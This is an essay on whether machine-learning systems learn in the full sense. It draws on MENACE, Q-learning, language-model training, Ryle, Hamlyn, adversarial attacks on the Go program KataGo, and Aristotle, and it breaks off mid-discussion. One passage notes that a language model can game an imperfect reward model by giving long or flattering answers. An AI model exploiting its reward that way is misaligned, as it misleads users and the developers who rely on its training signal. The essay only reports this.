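# Do machines that learn from interaction learn in the full sense? Skill, understanding and purpose

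## What counts as learning, and how machines learn from interaction

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs that get better at a task through experience, whereas an ordinary program only follows rules a person has written. Some of these programs try something, receive a signal of how well it went, and adjust. Others copy examples or take corrections from people. Engineers have called this "learning" since the 1950s, but not everyone accepts the term. Those who do hold that learning is improvement through experience, while critics hold that the machines pick up a skill at most and that learning in the full sense takes something more.

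A very simple machine is enough to show the disagreement. In 1960 Donald Michie, a former wartime codebreaker teaching surgical science at Edinburgh, wanted a machine that could learn noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He had no computer, so he built it out of matchboxes and named it MENACE. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how it works in *Machine Learning Explained*. Each of about three hundred boxes stands for one position in which it is the machine's turn. The box holds coloured beads, with one colour for each square worth playing. An operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead without looking, and plays the square of that colour. After a loss, the operator throws away every bead drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

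The beads do their work. Brooks simulated the machine and found that before any training it lost 76 per cent of its games against a perfect opponent and drew the rest. After about 200 games against that opponent it usually drew every time, which is the best anyone can do. (Michie reported that the original was winning most of its games after 220. Neither Brooks nor the others whose simulations he looked at saw it do that well, and Brooks suspects that Michie picked his training games with care.)

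A person with that record would have learned the game, and on a generous view, so has MENACE. A stricter view starts from what the boxes don't represent, such as three in a row. If the beads in one box come to favour completing a diagonal, the boxes where a column needs completing don't change. Brooks compares MENACE with a beginner who completes their own three if they can, otherwise blocks their opponent's, and moves at random the rest of the time. That beginner wins 86 per cent of games against a random opponent, a level MENACE reached only after about 4,000 games of practice. The boxes don't represent a game either. The human opponent starts each game, keeps the board, and announces who won.

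Brooks writes that he would not quibble with saying MENACE learns, but he counts "learning" among what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have so many meanings that people understand them differently. Other critics say that no machine of this general kind has really learned anything.

### Broad definitions

The view that machines do learn rests on definitions that are easy to meet. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote a program to play checkers (draughts), popularised the phrase "machine learning". In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who programmed it, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He declined to discuss the philosophy and justified the word "learning" by the computer's behaviour. His opening sentence says that he was making a computer behave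 in a way that we would call learning if people or animals did it.

Samuel used two procedures, one much closer than the other to what most people think of as learning. The first simply stored positions with their scores. When a later search ended at a stored position, that position's score already reflected several moves of looking ahead, so the program in effect searched further ahead than before. Samuel called this rote learning and admitted that it was hardly an advanced form. The second procedure adjusted the weights in a formula for judging positions, which is closer to what machine learning does now.

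Many sources credit Samuel with a different definition, in which machine learning gives computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed", and cite the 1959 paper for it. The philosopher of education Zdenko Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, reports that the cited article contains no such definition. In the article's introduction, Samuel instead expresses the hope that programming computers to learn from experience will eventually remove much of the need for detailed programming. The popular definition is also useless for the present dispute, because it assumes that computers can learn, which is what the sceptic denies.

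Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, gave a better definition, which does not use the word "learn" to explain learning. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For MENACE, T is noughts and crosses, E is the games it has played, and P might be the share of games it does not lose.

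Whether a machine has learned then depends on P, the performance measure. When Brooks trained his simulated MENACE against an opponent that moved at random, its wins against that opponent rose from 59 to 86 per cent. Against a perfect opponent, the same trained machine typically still lost 72 per cent of the time, barely better than with no training, and in some runs it ended up considerably worse than it had started. So the same 4,000 games count as learning if P is measured against the random opponent, but as little improvement, or even harm, if it is measured against the perfect one. The definition is also very broad. Patricia Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on Mitchell's definition, pointed out that it covers a database whose users update the entries, since the updates improve its answers to queries. Few people would say that an address book learns when somebody writes in it. A sceptic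 can reasonably reply that if the definition covers an address book, the fact that it also covers MENACE doesn't show much.

Psychologists use a broad definition of learning that does not require improvement. In the version that Kodelja takes from the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, learning is any modification of an organism's behaviour as a result of experience. *Learning in Plants*, an article on conditioning and the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists what most such definitions share: observers infer learning from behaviour rather than seeing it directly, and the change must last, come from experience of a situation, and not be the product of growth, tiredness or the time of day. Someone who picks up a losing habit at cards has learned something under this definition, but not under Mitchell's, which requires improvement.

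Researchers still disagree about how to define learning. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. They distinguish definitions based on a change in behaviour from those based on a change inside the system. Behaviour alone seems to be too little, since a person can store a fact and never act on it. The word "experience" is also a problem, because it suggests awareness, and few people would say that a computer experiences anything. They propose that a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change as a result, so that it could behave differently and would react differently to the same information. They intend this definition to cover organisms, machines and groups. MENACE meets it, and the address book arguably does too, so replacing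 "experience" with "information" avoids the suggestion of awareness without making the standard any harder to meet.

In this report, learning in the broad sense means lasting improvement at a task as a result of experience. This definition combines Mitchell's criterion of improvement with the psychologists' requirement that it last. Learning in the full sense is a neutral label for whatever stricter critics require beyond improved performance, which varies from critic to critic.

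### Two senses of "real learning"

The question of whether machine learning is "real" learning is confusing because, as Kodelja points out, "real" has two senses. It can distinguish learning from something that only looks like learning, as when we distinguish real gold from pyrite. It can also mean the highest form of human learning, in which the learner understands what is learned and gains knowledge, defined as justified true belief. A machine can learn in the first sense without learning in the second.

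The strictest critics Kodelja discusses argue from mathematics that an agent has really learned a function only if it understands the function's formal definition, can produce the right value for every input, and can prove those values correct. They argued that no existing form of machine learning met these conditions. Kodelja accepts this conclusion on their terms, but points out that the same terms exclude conditioning, learning by observation and most of the learning psychologists study in animals. Yet hardly anyone says that animals do not learn. He concludes that the critics deny machines only the highest form of learning, and that machine learning is a lower kind, on a level with animal learning and the simpler forms of human learning.

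Kodelja's argument for that conclusion has a weak point. He argues that Samuel's rote procedure is enough to settle the matter, because if it is as real as human rote learning, the more sophisticated programs must be learning too. But in a footnote he quotes Hamlyn's view that even in rote learning people have to understand what is going on. A child reciting the seven times table knows that these are numbers and that somebody will want the answers. Samuel's program had no comparable understanding of the positions it stored. Someone who already doubts that storing them was learning will need a separate reason to accept the comparison. The distinction between the two senses survives this objection, and it still prevents the common mistake of concluding that a machine does not learn because it lacks the highest kind of learning.

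### Reinforcement learning step by step

Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them over time. MENACE already has all the parts of a reinforcement learner. A *state* is the situation the learner is in, which in MENACE is a board position with its own matchbox. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state, represented by a bead. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In MENACE it consists of the proportions of the bead colours, so with six red beads and two amber ones in a box, MENACE plays red three times in four. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the system is doing, and the term does not imply that the system feels or wants it. In MENACE the reward is three extra beads, one extra bead, or the loss of the bead drawn.

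Somebody has to decide what earns reward. In Samuel's program, the corresponding choice was the sign of the term that compared the two sides' pieces. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

MENACE handles one thing crudely. After a loss the operator removes a bead from every box opened in the game, including the boxes where the move was excellent. Deciding which of many earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a later result is the problem of *credit assignment*. An influential solution came in 1989, when Christopher Watkins described Q-learning in his doctoral thesis at Cambridge. The idea is to store, for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking it. Write this estimate Q(s,a), for action a in state s. After every single step,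 the learner revises it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[R + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Here R is the reward that has just arrived, s' is the new state, and a' is the best action there according to the current estimates. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The part in square brackets is the temporal difference error. As Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, it compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, the reward that has just arrived plus the reward now expected from the new state. If the new estimate is higher than the old one, the error is positive and the old estimate goes up. The step size α sets how far it moves toward the new one, so with α = 0.5 it moves halfway.

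For example, a learner in a two-step corridor starts in square A, steps to square B, and then steps to the end, where it receives a reward of 1. Its only action is to step forward. The estimates for A and B both start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

On the first pass, the step from A brings no reward and leads to B, where the value is still 0, so the value at A stays at 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. The step from B brings the reward, and nothing follows it, so the value at B becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second pass, the step from A again brings no reward, but the value at B is now 0.5, so the value at A becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The value at B then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

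| After pass | Value of stepping from A | Value of stepping from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

The value of A rises even though no reward ever arrives there, because credit moves back from the step that the reward followed to the earlier step that made it possible. With more passes, the two values approach 0.9 and 1. In a longer corridor, credit would move back one more square on each pass. In a maze with forks, the same process would lead the learner to pass up a small reward nearby for a larger one later.

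The same arithmetic makes the learner slow to adjust when rewards disappear. Suppose the reward is removed after the second pass. On the third, the value at B drops to 0.375, but the value at A rises to 0.45, because A still draws on B's old estimate. University of Maryland course notes, also titled *Machine Learning*, describe a larger example. A simulated chipmunk, running Q-learning on a grid, took about 1,000 turns to learn where to find nuts. At turn 10,000 the researchers moved the nuts from the trees to the ground, and the chipmunk needed far more than twice as long to adapt, because it had to unlearn its old policy bit by bit. The researchers then added a small unit that discarded the policy whenever rewards stayed low for more than a few turns. With this unit, the chipmunk again took about 1,000 turns. The researchers could design this fix because they understood what had gone wrong,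 and sceptics have this kind of help in mind when they ask who in these experiments is doing the learning.

A table of values works for a corridor or a small grid, but a video game has too many possible screens to list. Engineers instead train a neural network to estimate the values. The network is a large set of simple, connected calculations, and training changes the numbers they use, called *weights*. DQN, a 2015 system that Butlin describes, took the pixels of Atari games as input and the score as its reward, and reached human-level performance. It had to train on each game separately, and it lost its ability at one game when it trained on another.

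### Supervised learning and the making of a language model

In *supervised learning*, the system learns from examples that come with the correct answer. Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The network receives a photograph and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training procedure compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the weights so that the network would give the right category a slightly higher probability next time. After training on enough photographs, the network labels new ones well.

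AlexNet's training differs from reinforcement learning in two ways. AlexNet's feedback contains the right answer, whereas DQN gets only a number and has to try other actions to find out whether they would have produced a higher one. AlexNet's answer also has no effect on which photograph comes next, whereas DQN's move changes the screen it sees next. A reinforcement learner can therefore learn to do one thing because it makes another possible. Butlin bases an account of agency and goals on the second difference.

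Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, go through training of both kinds. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model is given a huge amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment. As with AlexNet, each prediction is compared with the correct answer and the weights are adjusted, but here the text itself supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything. Pretraining involves no interaction, because the model's guesses don't affect the text it sees next. The resulting model can continue almost any document plausibly, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, many of them written by people, which is supervised learning again.

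Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. Here the state is the conversation so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the probabilities the model gives to the possible next pieces. Developers obtain the reward in two main ways.

One way to reward a language model uses human judgements. People read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and its prediction serves as the language model's reward. Because this reward is only an estimate of human approval, the language model can score well by exploiting errors in it, for instance by giving long or flattering answers if the reward model overrates them.

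The other way uses tasks whose results a program can check. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and software either passes its tests or fails. The model makes many attempts, and the checker rewards those that succeed. In some tasks the model runs code, reads the error messages and tries again. Each action then changes what the model sees next, which brings training closest to the trial and error of the game-playing programs.

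To update the model at this stage, common methods raise the probability of the choices made in answers that scored better than other attempts at the same task, and lower it for the choices made in worse ones. The Q-learning rule is less common here. In the simplest versions, every piece of text in an answer gets equal credit, much as Michie treated every bead drawn in a game the same way.

Some AI researchers see little learning by the machine in this whole sequence. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare current models with children, who decide for themselves what to attend to and when to watch, try or ask. For a model, engineers choose the data, design the rewards and fix the order of the stages, so that learning is "outsourced" to human experts. The same complaint would apply to MENACE. Michie noticed that a position and its mirror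 image are equivalent in the game, which cut the number of boxes from 2,201 to 304, and MENACE could not have discovered this by adjusting its beads. But a system can still learn when others arrange its learning, as a pupil does when teachers choose every exercise. Dupoux and colleagues make a good case that these systems do not learn autonomously, which is a narrower claim than their title. They also say that models learn essentially nothing once deployed, which raises the separate issue of weights that no longer change.

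### The form of the sceptical arguments

Critics who agree on little else tend to argue in the same way:

1. Learning in the full sense requires X.
2. These machines lack X.
3. Therefore these machines do not learn in the full sense.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Human and animal learning give reason to doubt the first one. If people clearly learn some things without X, then X is at most a feature of some learning. Brooks offers a possible example when he suggests that people may learn to keep their balance in something like the way MENACE learns, with falls as feedback and no access to what is changing inside them. A critic can answer that learning to balance is not learning in the full sense either, but then the claim about machines matters much less, because a good deal of human learning would also fall short.

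The second premise is about particular machines, so it can be true of one and false of another. Michie's matchboxes contain no concept of a row, but a network with billions of weights might, and finding out takes experiments on that network. X must also mean the same thing in both premises. If "understanding" means what a competent child has in the first premise and what a professor of mathematics has in the second, both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

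Five candidates for X are common. Many critics require the learner to understand why a method works, well enough to explain it and to tell when it will fail. A second candidate, easily confused with the first, is that the learner understands what the learning is for, that is, the reason for acquiring a capacity. An apprentice may understand this from the first day without yet understanding the method. Some philosophers require a goal, an outcome that the whole system chooses its actions to achieve. Others think that something must be at stake for the learner, so that success and failure matter to it and not only to the people who built it. The fifth candidate is a social requirement that the learner take part in a practice with others and answer to standards that they share.

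## Skill, habit and conditioning

People who doubt that machines learn often grant that the machines acquire something, and call it a skill, a habit or conditioning as if the three words meant the same thing. *Conditioning* is a process. A dog that often hears a tone just before being fed starts to salivate at the tone, and a rat that gets a pellet for pressing a lever presses it more often. Such a process can produce a *habit*, which is a fixed way of responding formed by repetition, or a *skill*, which is an ability that adjusts to new circumstances and can correct its own errors. Reinforcement learning resembles the rat's training closely enough to raise the question of whether it produces habits or skills.

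### Drill and training

The contrast between habit and skill owes most to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people build up habits by drill and intelligent capacities by training. An army recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he can do it without thinking. He can't learn marksmanship or map-reading by repetition alone. Training in these includes plenty of drill, but the instructor also criticises, gives examples and makes the recruit use his own judgement, so that he learns something from each attempt about how to make the next one. In skilled action, earlier performances change later ones, whereas a habitual performance copies the one before.

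On Ryle's account, a skilled person takes care to get things right by some standard. She notices and corrects her lapses, and she adjusts to new cases. Good results alone don't show any of this. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a circus seal may perform its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle would not call either intelligent, because neither applies a standard to what it does.

On Ryle's account, a machine could be checked for care, because he thought care showed in how a person acts over time and was not a separate inner event. His example of a marksman amounts to a test. One bull's-eye may be luck, so an observer would need to watch more shots, with a stronger wind, a different range or a moving target. If the second shot went wide, the observer would check whether the third and fourth came closer.

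MENACE, the matchbox machine, improves with practice but does not adjust to anything new. No lesson carries over from one box to another, and the machine would have no move in a position without its own box. It therefore acquires something closer to a large collection of habits than to a skill.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle's distinction is part of a larger argument about whether knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. He opposed the view, now called intellectualism, that an action is intelligent because the agent first consults a truth or rule and then applies it. He argued that consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required consulting a further rule, and so on, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that "knowing how" cannot be defined as a kind of "knowing that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*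 notes that philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct his argument.

In the best-known reply, published half a century later, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. The regress depends on the assumption that using knowledge always means contemplating it first, which they denied. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without thinking about it. If "contemplating" means something that happens automatically, it is not a further action that requires know-how, and the regress stops.

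On their positive account, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. You must also grasp that way practically, as something to do, not merely as something you have read about. You can have this knowledge without having the ability. A ski instructor, for example, may know how to perform a stunt that she cannot perform herself.

Other philosophers have defended Ryle's side. In *Against Intellectualism*, Noë thinks that a regress argument similar to the one Stanley and Williamson present can succeed, though he does not defend their version. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012) defends, with qualifications, the traditional view that knowing how to do something is having the ability to do it, mainly because of what learning to do something involves. This motivation is promising, since someone who has read every manual on swimming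 but sinks in the pool has not yet learned how to swim. An intellectualist has to say that this reader still lacks the right practical grasp of the facts, and it isn't obvious what that grasp is if it isn't the ability to swim.

If a machine plays a game superbly but states nothing about it, the lack of statements does little to settle whether it knows how to play, on either view. Ryle pointed out that a witty person may be unable to give any recipe for making jokes, and Stanley and Williamson do not require people to put into words the way of riding that they know. For an intellectualist, the machine must also know a fact, so a sceptic who thinks that machines have no beliefs can deny that it knows how to play, however well it plays. But Ryle's test concerns the play itself, so a sceptic who accepts that test has to find a failure there. On Ryle's view, a chatbot that prints sound advice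 about bicycles but controls no bicycle does not know how to ride. Stanley and Williamson could also deny that it knows how, since correct sentences are not enough for a practical grasp.

### Hamlyn's argument that conditioning is not learning

Hamlyn, the source of the broad definition of learning as any change in behaviour through experience, thought that human learning takes more than that. As Kodelja reports it, his argument is that conditioning is not learning at all:

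1. Learning must at least involve acquiring knowledge through experience.
2. Changes in behaviour that are due to learning must result from that knowledge.
3. Conditioning can change behaviour without meeting these requirements.
4. Therefore being conditioned is not a form of learning.

A dog that salivates at a tone has undergone a lasting change through experience, so it has learned in the psychologists' sense. It may also know that food is coming. Hamlyn's argument still applies, because the dog must salivate *as a result of* that knowledge, and the pairing of tone and food may have produced the expectation and the saliva separately. People can be conditioned in the same way to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air. They may know that the puff is coming, but their blink doesn't result from a conclusion they have drawn about it.

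Suppose that the same dog also trots to the hatch where its food appears. The experimenters move the hatch across the room while the dog watches, and at the next tone it goes to the new place by a route it has never practised. The natural explanation is that it knows where the food will come from and acts on that knowledge. The dog's movement to the hatch could therefore meet Hamlyn's conditions even though its salivation in the same experiment does not. The argument excludes some effects of conditioning, but it doesn't show that a conditioned animal has learned nothing.

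Kodelja replies as he did to the mathematical critics. Almost nobody denies that animals learn, he says, and views like Hamlyn's are exceptions to the generally accepted use of the word. He suggests that the argument concerns only human learning, since animal learning by definition does not include acquiring knowledge. His appeal to usage means that critics must defend their strict conditions rather than assume them. But Hamlyn could accept that animals learn. In a sentence Kodelja quotes, Hamlyn speaks of abilities that animals acquire "through learning" with little or no understanding. Kodelja also concedes too much when he excludes knowledge from animal learning. No definition should rule it out in advance, because a dog that goes back to where it buried a bone knows where the bone is.

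The scope of Hamlyn's argument depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowledge is limited to facts that the learner could state and justify, a child who can now balance on a bicycle after practice has probably not learned anything. If knowing how also counts, anyone who has gained a skill through practice has gained knowledge through experience and acts on it, and the argument excludes only those who have gained a habit. The same would hold for a machine, so the question becomes how well a trained machine copes when circumstances change.

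### Small changes to a video game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, one of the strongest reinforcement learners of its day, on the standard game. They then tested it, without further training, on versions where the layout had changed but the ball and paddle worked exactly as before. One version of A3C saw only the screen, and another also received labels for the objects on it. The researchers compared both with their own system, a Schema Network, which learns local rules of cause and effect (if the ball meets a brick of this colour, a reward follows) and plans by working backwards from a reward it could reach.

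| Version of Breakout | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Block of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to keep up, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

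A player who has grasped that the paddle sends the ball back should hardly notice when the paddle sits a few pixels higher. A3C scored poorly after that change, which suggests a narrow skill, like that of a marksman who can hit the target from only one spot. But the experiment has a serious gap. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the unmodified game, so the table doesn't show how far its score fell. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what researchers now commonly use for Atari games, so it may have done badly on the variations because it had barely learned Breakout.

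The Schema Network is also a machine that learned from interaction, and it handled the new layouts without extra practice. So the failure, if it was one, belongs to a method of training and not to machines as such. (It did have help: its designers gave it the objects ready-made, and built in the assumption that causes are local.)

Kansky and colleagues assumed that people would cope with the variations. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this, using agents that had each trained on 200 million frames. They altered the memory of running Atari games, mostly to make the games easier. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. That removed a cue, because the paddle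 normally follows the ball and earlier work had found that agents learn to read the ball's height from it. Maps of what the network responds to had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to play as people do.

About 130 people each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse.

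Two features of the design exaggerate the contrast. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary change would make an agent fail. The people also had 15 minutes to get used to the new version, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Even so, an agent that does worse at crossing a road when the traffic stops has missed something about crossing roads. The failures were also uneven. IMPALA's average score over a larger set of variations was still above the human expert level. Changes of colour had almost no effect on agents that first picked out the objects on the screen, though these agents still failed under most changes to the rules of play.

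### A weak player that beats the strongest Go programs

The Atari agents were trained on one unvarying game, so perhaps we should expect no more than habits from them. Go is a harder case for the sceptic. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. Almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, so no stock of fixed responses could win. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. By Ryle's test of new cases, it seems to have a skill.

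Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

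The adversary first won on a technicality, because KataGo, playing without looking ahead, would pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. The researchers added a simple rule limiting when KataGo could pass, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained again, and the new adversary used a stranger method. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but takes none. Its estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

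This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned to beat KataGo the same way himself. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving KataGo nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

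Ryle's marksman also misses, but his next shots come closer. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, which made it clearer whether KataGo could correct its error. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developers had begun to start a small share of its practice games from positions with rings in them. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against an adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program on a transformer, in case the fault lay in the convolutional network design that KataGo and similar programs share. They trained a new attacker against each finished defence.

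| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. After practice on ring positions, KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, and the version that went through nine rounds could beat all the earlier attackers. New attackers took more compute to train and won less often, but most of them won with another ring, of a different size or with different stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that a human player would find these differences subtle and the attack no harder to stop, since the defender can usually just capture the small inner group before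 losing the ring. KataGo's training had corrected particular mistakes without correcting the general one, as Ryle would expect of drill.

A different network design may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer parts judged ring positions better than most Go programs do. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, so the win rates of their attacks may not hold against later versions.

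### Language models in games

Language models acting as agents, the systems that now attract most attention, don't train on a single game. This makes them less likely to fail in the way the Atari agents did, but they may have read about the game they are tested on. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes SpireBench, a test built on the card game Slay the Spire, in which researchers consistently renamed every term in the game. The rules stayed the same, so a player who relied only on the rules would do just as well. The renaming showed that the models' performance depended partly on what they already knew about the game. The best models matched an average human player but fell behind experts as games grew longer. Renaming might also lower a human player's score, so the models' reliance on prior knowledge doesn't show that this part of their ability is a habit.

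*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing self-correction, because people and agents both had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games over repeated attempts. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 per cent of the time and the agents 22 per cent. The agents also repeated themselves more. Consecutive attempts at the same fixed game had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people, where 1 means identical play.

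Going by these figures, the agents seem to stay longer than people do with a method that works moderately well. But the difference between 22 and 33 per cent is one of degree, and it doesn't imply that agents never recover. The comparison is also rough, since a player whose best score is already close to the maximum has little room to beat it. The best human players did better in games that called for new strategies, while agents did better in games that called for long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

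### Blind spots in people

Expert humans also fail in odd ways. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. People still have the skill of judging lengths by eye, so one systematic error is not enough to turn a skill into a habit.

The game studies also include human examples. When Blüml and colleagues changed the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, people's scores fell. The researchers suggest that players may have been tired, and may also have learned a safe route that was useless in the new maze. In *Learn2Play Bench*, some people tested less or stopped testing in later attempts at one game. Tseng and colleagues describe Go beginners who hurry to capture stones that their opponent could not have saved. This wastes moves but can accidentally protect them from a later attack that uses those stones. When they improve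 enough to see that the capture is unnecessary, they lose that protection.

Researchers have also searched for weaknesses of this kind much harder in KataGo than in people. Wang and colleagues could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and keep whatever worked. Nobody can play a human professional a million times with her memory wiped after each game, and such a search might find weaknesses in her too. So the Go results can't show that people lack them. The results do refute the idea that playing at a superhuman level guarantees even ordinary competence in every position, but they don't undermine the evidence that KataGo handles most new positions superbly.

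People and these programs differ more in what happens after a mistake is discovered. The person looking at the two lines still sees them as unequal, but she can use a ruler instead of relying on her eyes. A Go teacher can easily tell a novice how to stop a ring attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, capturing the inner group first is enough to stop several of the attacks they found, and another can be stopped by not filling the last empty point next to one's own stones. KataGo's developers corrected it by selecting positions and retraining the network, but a slightly different ring could still beat it.

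## Understanding why a method works

A Go player who understands why a ring attack works can stop it whatever the size of the ring, which KataGo could not do even after retraining. Failures like this lead many critics to say that a learner must also understand why its method works. This is different from understanding why one is learning the method, since a child may be able to explain why long division works and still see no point in learning it.

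### Aristotle on experience and art

The requirement to understand why a method works goes back at least to the fourth century BC. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle compares two people who treat the sick. One remembers that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain disease. Aristotle says this person has experience, and knows that the remedy works but not why. The other judges that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has the disease, and knows the cause. Aristotle says this person has art, by which he means the kind of expertise a trained doctor has.

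Aristotle thinks experience is worth at least as much as theory for practical purposes. Experienced people succeed more often than people who have theory without experience, because a doctor treats a particular patient, such as Callias, rather than mankind in general, and someone who knows only the rule may fail to recognise a case it applies to. But he considers those who know the cause wiser, and takes their ability to teach as a sign of their knowledge. He compares manual labourers, who work out of habit, to fire, which burns without knowing what it does.

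A sceptic could say the same of a trained network. But Aristotle never denies that people of experience have learned. In the same chapter he says that any animal with memory and hearing can learn from a teacher, and that people arrive at art through experience. He is ranking what learners end up with, so a critic who claims that machines don't learn at all has to add a premise. Aristotle's doctor can also make judgements about a whole class of patients, and he knows the cause. A learner could have one of these advantages without the other. For example, a machine might find a rule that holds for every bilious patient with a fever without representing anything about what bile does.

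Standards differ on how much of a cause someone has to grasp to understand why something happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", seems for Aristotle to require seeing how observed facts follow from first principles. People today apply a much looser standard and readily say that someone understands why her coffee spilled if she knows that her knee knocked the table.

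### What someone who understands can do

A person can have the right answer to a "why" question without understanding why. In an example that the philosopher Duncan Pritchard made well known, a parent tells a small child that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child has the correct explanation from a reliable source, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, describes what the child lacks as a set of abilities. Suppose that q is the reason why p. Someone who understands why p believes that p, believes that q is why, and in the right circumstances can:

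1. follow someone else's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude that p, or that p is likely, from the information that q
4. conclude that p′ from the information that q′, where these are similar to p and q but not the same
5. give the right explanation, q, for p
6. give the right explanation, q′, for p′

A pupil can memorise long division as a series of steps: divide, multiply, subtract, bring down the next digit. To work out 852 ÷ 6, he finds that 6 goes into 8 once and leaves 2. He brings down the 5 to make 25, and 6 goes into 25 four times and leaves 1. He then brings down the 2 to make 12, and 6 goes into 12 twice. His answer, 142, is right, and he will probably get the next hundred problems right too.

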